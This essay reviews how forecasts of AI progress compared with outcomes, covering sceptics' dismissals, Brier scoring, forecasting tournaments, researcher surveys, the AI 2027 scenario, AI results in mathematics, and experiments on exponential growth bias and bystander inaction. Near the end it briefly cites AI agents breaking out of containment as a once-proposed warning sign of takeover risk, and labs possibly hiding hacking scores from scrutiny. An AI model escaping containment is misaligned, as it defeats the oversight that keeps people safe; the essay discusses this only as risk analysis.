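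The clustering is a stronger point for the sceptics. If forecasters in 1970 and in 2010 both said twenty years, the number reflects habit more than evidence. AI Impacts notes on another page that the predicted dates span about a century, so most must be wrong, though the spread as a whole may still be informative.

However, the long run of failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Most early forecasters underestimated how much computation and data they would need, and failures that share a cause should count more like one failure than many independent ones. They are also weak evidence against a forecast that corrects the mistake. Moravec corrected it by estimating when computers would be powerful enough, which he put decades away.

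### Second thoughts

Some well-known sceptics have since changed their minds. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews looks back at an article he wrote for Vox in 2015 after a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. He had expected people to talk about malaria nets, but most were discussing dangerous AI. He feared that speculation about "a technology that didn't exist" was diverting a useful movement. He now calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

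Matthews blames two rules of thumb. The first was that if AI were about to matter so much, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing, and neither was happening. By Gwern's test, the insurers' silence is evidence only if they would have spoken up had the forecasts been right, and Matthews now thinks such institutions either predict badly or hardly try. The second was a dislike of anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because they were already on the road, but a machine that outsmarted people required several leaps of imagination.

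Matthews's new rule is to trust the people who were right. The rule selects forecasters after the outcome is known, a common weakness that he partly admits when he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists with a poor record. He also works for Open Philanthropy, since renamed, which funds research on AI risk. The more modest change in his thinking is more convincing. He still thinks economic growth of 30% a year is unlikely, but he now listens to arguments for it that he would have rejected outright in 2015.

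In June 2022 Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" in *The Economist*. Asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, the model had given a date in October 2016. A year later he reversed his position, saying in an interview that his core beliefs about the mind were collapsing and that he had expected such machines to take far longer. Hinton said in 2023 that he too had thought human-level AI was thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer thought so.

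### Which dismissals were reasonable

Before 2012 it was reasonable to doubt any date for human-level AI. Nobody could name a method that was clearly working, and the people offering dates had not explained why earlier predictions had failed. The case for doubt weakened after 2012, and after GPT-3 it was no longer reasonable to assume that language models would soon stop improving, though it was still reasonable to be unsure what the improvement would lead to. Hofstadter's trick questions exposed a real failing, but he wrongly treated it as permanent, as Stoll had done with the disorder of the early web.

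Ignoring the danger was a mistake even for people with good reasons to doubt the predicted dates. Preparation is worthwhile when the probability of harm times the size of the loss exceeds the cost of preparing (p × L > C), so a sceptic can reject it only if the probability is tiny or the cost is large. In 2015 the world spent a few million dollars a year on AI safety research, so even a 1% chance of human-level AI within a few decades would have justified more of it. Ng and Matthews could have supported that work while keeping all their doubts about the technology. Neither gave a probability, so neither had to consider how small it would need to be to justify ignoring the danger.

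## How AI forecasts have scored against what happened

Ng and Matthews gave no probabilities when they expressed their doubts in 2015, so those doubts can't be scored. Since 2016, several groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters for dates and probabilities, and have kept all the answers. Most of these people expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. They were more accurate about economic growth and employment, which they expected to change little at first.

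### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question,

score = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's record is the average over many questions.

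The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, provides an example. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025, and a group of experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 AI systems reached it. The superforecasters therefore score

(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95,

and the experts (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. Both groups would have done far better by tossing a coin. The two scores look similar even though the experts gave the event almost four times the probability, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes one small probability from another. If AI had failed, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

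The formula gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who privately believes the probability is q, but states p, can expect an average score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the expected score.

One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, because someone who gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a correction that reduces the penalty for doing badly on hard questions and the credit for doing well on easy ones. The evidence against AI forecasters is that they missed repeatedly, and nearly always in the same direction.

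### The tournament of 2022

Both olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to see whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade one another. Participants worked in teams through four stages (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*), and the institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Participants made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

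The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of the 38 concerned AI's performance on tests. MATH consists of problems from American high-school mathematics contests, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY asks questions about long passages of text. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

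| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every line but still gave each result less than a 50% chance. Yet over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

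Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Someone who knew in 2022 that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject could not have used that knowledge to tell which specialists to believe.

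Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

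Superforecasters had already underestimated AI progress in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021. They predicted the best scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for June 2022. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they expected about 13% on MATH and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than they did. MATH's creators had encouraged low forecasts by reporting in January 2021 that larger models were improving on it only very slowly.

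Steinhardt learned from the miss and published new forecasts in mid-2022 for July 2023. The results fell near the middle of his predicted range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The superforecasters in the tournament could have seen the same earlier scores, but they continued to underestimate AI performance on both tests.

Discussion sometimes made a forecast worse. The AI experts in the tournament first gave much higher figures than the superforecasters for the cost of the most expensive training run of 2030, then lowered them after talking to the superforecasters, as a reader of the tournament's report pointed out in a comment on the Planned Obsolescence article. Both groups' final forecasts were between about $100 million and $180 million. In April 2023, Altman said GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

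The tournament's long-range questions are still open. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046, for an AI that could pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. Only nine AI experts answered, so a few different respondents could have changed their median considerably. The answers also depended on the wording. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. When a follow-up survey with a somewhat different definition asked them directly about AGI by 2070, they gave 13%, despite the extra twenty years.

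### What AI researchers expected

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 and has repeated the survey since. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which ran from June to August of that year, the date was 2060. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, the date dropped to 2047, and respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027.

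The forecast thus moved by one year in the six years before ChatGPT and by thirteen in the year around its release. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions were almost identical, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the group invited researchers who had published at six venues, up from two. Even so, many researchers seem to have changed their minds at about the same time as the public and in response to the same product, although GPT-3 had been available to them for two years.

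Survey respondents did better with narrower questions at first. The 2016 respondents overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language, but their dates were reasonable overall. The 2022 respondents did worse, according to Planned Obsolescence. That summer they thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could write one within months.

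The medians for human-level AI are less reliable than they look. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the researchers' median was more than 69 years later when the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead of human-level machine intelligence. But a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. When asked about labour, respondents may have been thinking of laws, customs and customers, though they were told to ignore these, or they may have had no settled opinion about either date.

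Analysts must also use judgement to turn the answers into a single date. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each set and then decide how to combine the curves. A sceptic who quoted "2060" in 2022 was therefore quoting a date that depended partly on the analysts' choices.

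### The surprise over mathematics

The largest recorded miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

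AI systems reached that milestone in less than two years, solving five of the six olympiad problems in July 2025. Harder results followed quickly. An OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question in algebra, in July (Fortune, 2026).

In September OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Two mathematicians had worked on it for a year with publicly available models without fully solving it. OpenAI used an internal model and about 10,000 AI agents, and finished in a few days at a cost of millions of dollars, according to *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？* in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition.

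In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, was 167 years old and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A computer has checked the proof, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, Brune and van Erven (2026) write that finding proofs is no longer the main bottleneck.

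A median of 2054 means that researchers, taken together, thought AI was as likely as not to need another thirty years, though they didn't rule out 2026. It needed 21 months. Forecasters with a better record did only somewhat better. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a Forecasting Research Institute project, regularly questions AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and skilled forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The event happened, so that forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But because the question had a single deadline, the score includes no extra penalty for the event coming fourteen years early.

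In October 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened its own version of the question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). Only 17 people had answered it, and their median forecast was December 2035. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, which can take years. These requirements explain some of the delay the forecasters expected, but probably not nine years of it.

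Hardly anyone predicted the real pace, but Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, forecast such advances in July 2025. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd, who tells the story, had given a 7% chance to AI solving a problem of this rank by December 2027 and calls that "woefully off". His forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, though Todd, unlike Marcus, at least gave a number. Schmidt deserves credit for this forecast, but one success is little evidence of how reliable his next one will be.

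Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. This was reasonable in 2024, when nearly all the evidence about AI and mathematics came from tests with answer keys. The gap turned out to be narrow, at least in a subject where a computer can check whether an argument is right.

The results changed the mind of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an influential doubter. He had written that models "keep getting more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict" but become useful only at the slower rate that their opponents expect (quoted by Epoch AI). Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every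 field by 2030. Mathematics was a major reason for the change. Similar progress in AI research is plausible, because much of that work also produces results that a computer can score. The case is weaker for fields such as law or management, where answers are harder to check.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who followed AI closely did much better over short periods. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year in AI, and Epoch AI reviewed the 421 participants' answers. Most of them worked in AI or had studied it, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030.

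| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
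| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exactly right and one was too high. The worst underestimate was on Cybench, partly because some forecasters guessed that laboratories would avoid publishing high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost a factor of two, even though the forecasters were among the most enthusiastic believers in AI. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, which would have produced at most $19 billion even from the correct figure, and revenue nearly quintupled. They also expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

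LEAP's members were more cautious, and AI exceeded their forecasts sooner. When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the other members expected. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest group had predicted the 2025 score months before the panel gave its answers. The group's members were less eminent than LEAP's, but they had probably paid more attention to the test, on which OpenAI's o3 model had recently raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

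Forecasts of AI agents were also too low. The research group METR measures the length of tasks an AI can handle by how long they would take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the rate was already $100 billion in July.

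Todd gives two reasons for his underestimates. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and since he could not tell whether this would last, he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge, but it guaranteed an underestimate if the new trend continued. He also misread low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as trivial even though it was a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%. This mistake resembles exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage.

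Forecasters may have underestimated how soon AI would beat superforecasters. On the LEAP panel, the median date for this was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters on its standard test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the questions settled so far favour short periods and plentiful data, where machines have an advantage. The panel's dates could still turn out to be right, because they were for AI beating superforecasters rather than matching them.

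### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains some of the boldest forecasts of the period, and they are unusually precise. In its scenario, published in April 2025, AI companies automate first programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because superintelligence could arrive decades after 2027 but at most about two years before it.

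*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If a score took twelve months to rise as much as the scenario predicted for six, progress was at 50% of the predicted pace. The average across the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65%. The scenario's rapid takeoff starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would start after 32 months, in late 2027.

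Accuracy varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its market value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The length of tasks that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, however, and progress was at 104% of the pace that the forecasters' model should have produced.

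People who grade their own predictions have some freedom of this kind, though Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet so others can check their work. In July 2026 they revised the overall figure to about 75%. By September the scenario's earnings estimate was too low. It had the leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year, while Todd puts Anthropic's rate at around $65 billion.

By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had slipped to 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028 because programming agents had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of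 the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

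The conclusion depends heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, but a date that moves by more than a year in three months is only a rough guide to urgency.

### Dates that came too early

Leaders of AI companies have made the opposite mistake. The website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. Altman's prediction is so vague that another judge might have counted it as correct, since programmers were already delegating real work to agents in 2025.

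The site has settled only five of its eleven forecasts, and it picks the most prominent ones, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The one success was Yudkowsky's, from a bet with Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected more gradual progress, about whether an AI would win gold at the olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky came closer than nearly everyone else, but he did not predict the win. When they made the bet, he put the chance only above 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%.

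Todd thinks the company leaders were only a little too optimistic. In his view, someone who heard them promise something in six months and expected it in six to eighteen would have done well. This rule fits the last few years' forecasts better than it fits Musk's, and it is easier to state in hindsight. Listeners also had good reason to be extra suspicious, because the leaders were raising money on the strength of their forecasts. The LEAP panel's experts were much more skeptical than Todd's rule would suggest. The great majority of their forecasts fell far short of what the leaders were saying, and in mathematics the experts were too skeptical.

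Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and in October 2026 he judged that it had. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for expecting this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy only as fast as people and organisations could change how they worked.

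The record so far fits their view, though it is easy to be right when forecasting little change in such large and slow-moving totals. Revenue is the exception. Customers increased their spending on AI almost fivefold in a year, which even enthusiasts failed to foresee, and they would hardly have done so if AI were not already useful to them.

### What the surprises imply about danger

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that sceptics of an AI takeover, himself included, used to expect plenty of warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment to hack websites, or AI solving Millennium Prize Problems. They would say, "*That* will be the time to panic!" Twenty years ago, he says, even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed. He thinks the signs have now appeared and that people who keep choosing new ones are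 playing a shell game.

His complaint is fair to anyone who really made that promise. For everybody else, the force of the surprise depends on why they thought the danger was small. The chance of a catastrophe by 2040, say, is

P(AI capable of it by 2040) × P(catastrophe, if AI is capable of it).

Suppose a sceptic put the first number at 10% and the second at 5%, for a total of 0.5%. If recent progress raises the first number to 60%, the total rises sixfold to 3%, even though the sceptic has learned nothing about whether powerful AI would be harmful. The test scores affect only the first number, so a sceptic who had always expected powerful AI soon but thought it would be safe has no such reason to change their estimate. The scores still matter a great deal, since so many people ignored the danger because they thought the technology was far away.

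The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This is a reason not to accept a superforecaster's low estimate of AI risk on reputation alone. But the accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices and bioweapons as well as AI, and people who were good at one subject were not necessarily good at another. The finding therefore does not show that being wrong about AI progress is irrelevant to a forecaster's estimate of AI risk.

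AI Digest's forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were also about as accurate on the year's questions as those who expected them later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. For example, a model could do very well on RE-Bench and still be unable to run a laboratory. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench consists of neat, separate tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things going on at once.

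Forecasts of dangerous abilities are more relevant than forecasts of school-style tests, and a few have been scored. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, very slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

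Forecasters were most wrong about the weapons rating. They expected models to struggle to invent new kinds of weapon, which seems to have been right, but they overlooked that a model could also reach the higher rating by substantially helping someone with only basic training. Epoch AI adds that superforecasters and biology experts in a separate study also drastically underestimated such help. Three ratings that a company gives its own products are weak evidence, and none of them measures actual harm. But they concern the danger directly, and here too the higher rating came sooner than forecasters expected.

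## Experiments on why people discount warnings

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how badly people judge quantities that grow by a constant percentage. This mistake may explain why some forecasters repeatedly underestimate AI, and it can make a correct forecast of rapid growth look absurd. Experiments from 1968 help explain why people who suspect a danger often do nothing until somebody else acts.

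### Straight-line guesses

Suppose that AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After n periods of four months it is

length = 2ⁿ hours.

Someone who sees the length rise from one hour to two and expects it to grow by another hour every four months will be right at first and then badly wrong.

| Time from the start | Straight-line guess | True length |
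|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 year | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 years | 7 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 years | 10 hours | 512 hours |

Drawing a new line each year still gives forecasts that are too low. In the last four months of the first year, the length rises from four hours to eight, so a line drawn then adds four hours every four months. It reaches 20 hours at the end of the second year, when the true figure is 64.

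*Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes the classic experiment on this bias, which William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for 1970 to 1974: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked some participants to predict the figure for 1979, and others to predict the year in which the index would reach 25,000 if nobody intervened. Each figure is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the index should pass 20,000 in 1979, and the experimenters took 25,000 as the right answer. In some versions, 90% of participants guessed less than half of that, and two thirds guessed less than a tenth. Participants did no better when they saw a graph or predicted each year in turn.

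The guesses followed a pattern. According to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, people do multiply by a constant factor, but one that is much too small. If the true factor is eᵇ, theirs is about

α × e^(βb),

with α at or just above 1 and β usually below 0.2. For the pollution index b is about 1, so the true factor is 2.7 a year, while a person with a β of 0.2 uses about 1.2. Five years on from 148, that person expects about 400 instead of 22,000.

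In 2022 Hanjo Hamann criticised the 1975 experiment because its numbers did not quite follow an exponential curve, and because pollution need not grow exponentially, so a participant who expected it to level off might have been sensible. Later experimenters avoided this problem by stating the growth rate. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) described an imaginary country with 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day. After 30 days it would have about a million. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports that the median guess among 115 people was 15,000. Adding 26% of the original 974 every day, without compounding, gives about 8,600.

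The wording made a large difference. When Schonger and Sele told another 111 people that cases doubled every three days, almost the same rate as 26% a day, the median guess rose to 256,000, though two thirds of them were still biased. People did worst when asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the growth to 9% a day. Among those given the 26% wording, the median answer was 8,600, and the correct answer was 986,330. This error matters most for decisions about warnings because it lowers people's estimate of L, the loss that preparation would avert, in the calculation p × L > C.

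Money and calculation tools hardly help people estimate exponential growth. Teichman and Zamir cite studies in which prizes of up to $75 did not improve accuracy, and another in which people with calculators or pencil and paper did no better than people without them. Students of economics and business did somewhat better than other students but were still biased. When researchers asked participants how they had reached their answers, about a third said they had simply multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods.

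Immediate feedback helps, and so does seeing fewer data points. People shown the series 3, 20, 148 predicted better than people shown 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 over the same period, because the jumps looked bigger. Someone who follows every small AI release might therefore underestimate the trend more than someone who looks once a year, though this is a guess from an experiment that used only numbers. Real data are also noisier than these series. In Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth.

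### Guessing case numbers in March 2020

The coronavirus let psychologists test the bias on a danger people were living through. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the second half of March 2020 with Americans on MTurk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

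In the first, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Because these days were already over, participants could not have been allowing for a future slowdown, although some may not have followed the figures. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Donald Trump's remarks playing down the virus. Teichman and Zamir cite this difference as a sign that people's wishes and loyalties affect the bias, as well as errors in arithmetic.

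The other two studies tested whether correcting the mistake changed people's support for measures against the virus. In one, half the participants first read a short reminder that many people wrongly assume steady growth, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses were more accurate than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more. In the last study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead, after five doublings, which multiply it by 32. People who had to estimate in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than people who estimated only the final number, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more.

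Lammers and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so the differences in support were probably due to the instructions. But these differences were less certain than the effect on the estimates. Chance alone would produce differences that large about one time in fifty in one study and about one time in forty in the other.

Exponential growth bias can explain only some of the dismissals of AI. Participants in these experiments mostly had to work out where a known trend would lead, whereas sceptics such as Gary Marcus doubted that the trend would continue. Scores on most AI tests can't grow exponentially for long, because they can't exceed 100%. The forecasters who expected AI revenue to triple in 2025 assumed compounding growth but chose too low a rate. The bias fits Todd's misreading of low test scores better, and it probably affects people who never look at the data more than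 those who do.

### The smoke-filled room

A person can judge a danger correctly and still do nothing about it. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) reports an experiment in which students filled in questionnaires while white smoke entered the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some were with actors told to ignore the smoke, and some were in groups of three with no actors.

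| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| One student with passive actors | 10% (1 of 10) |
| Three ordinary students | 38% (3 of 8 groups) |

Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* describes an experiment in which each student sat with actors while smoke filled the room. The actors glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing, and if the student asked about it they said, "I dunno." Nine of the ten students stayed for the full six minutes without reporting the smoke. The sample is small, but the result is very unlikely to be luck. If each student had still had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, one or none of the ten would have done so about three times in 100,000.

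The groups of ordinary students are more revealing, because nobody was acting. If three people each have a 75% chance of reporting smoke and ignore one another, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%.

Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, so each student must have been much less likely to act in a group than alone.

The two common explanations are that people hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, and that they sincerely decide there is no danger because everyone else looks calm. Latané and Darley favoured the second, and students who had stayed put said the smoke was probably something else. The two processes can also reinforce each other, when each person hides some worry and mistakes the others' hidden worry for calm. It matters which is stronger, because better evidence should help people who have misjudged the danger, but people who are afraid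 of embarrassment may need permission to act.

Researchers have since found in many staged situations that the presence of others discourages people from helping. Hodder Education's *bystander intervention* points out that the early studies were limited because neither the victims nor the bystanders were in real danger. A student in a university laboratory may also reasonably assume that somebody is in charge of the building.

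### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky begins his 2017 essay with this experiment and then asks why people leave a building when a fire alarm rings. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. Yet people who would stay seated when they saw the smoke leave when they hear the alarm. Yudkowsky concludes that, besides providing evidence, the alarm creates common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody loses face by leaving.

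If so, people misread their own hesitation. They believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are worried about what others will think. Yudkowsky suggests a test for someone who gives AGI a 50% chance within some number of years but feels too uncertain to do anything. They imagine that everyone else gave it the same chance and agreed on the right response. If they would then feel comfortable acting now, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back.

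Yudkowsky then argues that nothing in AI will work as an alarm, because people can explain any achievement away, often rightly. The first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be ones that are easier than anyone thought, so when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned as much about chess as about AI. Leading researchers had said they would be convinced that AGI was near only if they could see how to build it with their current tools, found that their work no longer felt difficult, or were impressed by how clever a machine seemed in conversation. Yudkowsky thought that none of this would happen until AGI had more or less arrived.

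He also doubted that researchers who called AGI distant had thought about it much. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists tentatively suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% or 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences. The story illustrates his point well, but one panel's hesitation is weak evidence about the whole field.

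From this he concludes that anyone who waits for an unmistakable sign will wait until it is too late to help much, and that the only alternative to not acting is to act, and feel awkward, while the evidence is still arguable. He adds that institutions that ignore a danger thirty years away will probably also mishandle an ambiguous sign that it is five years away.

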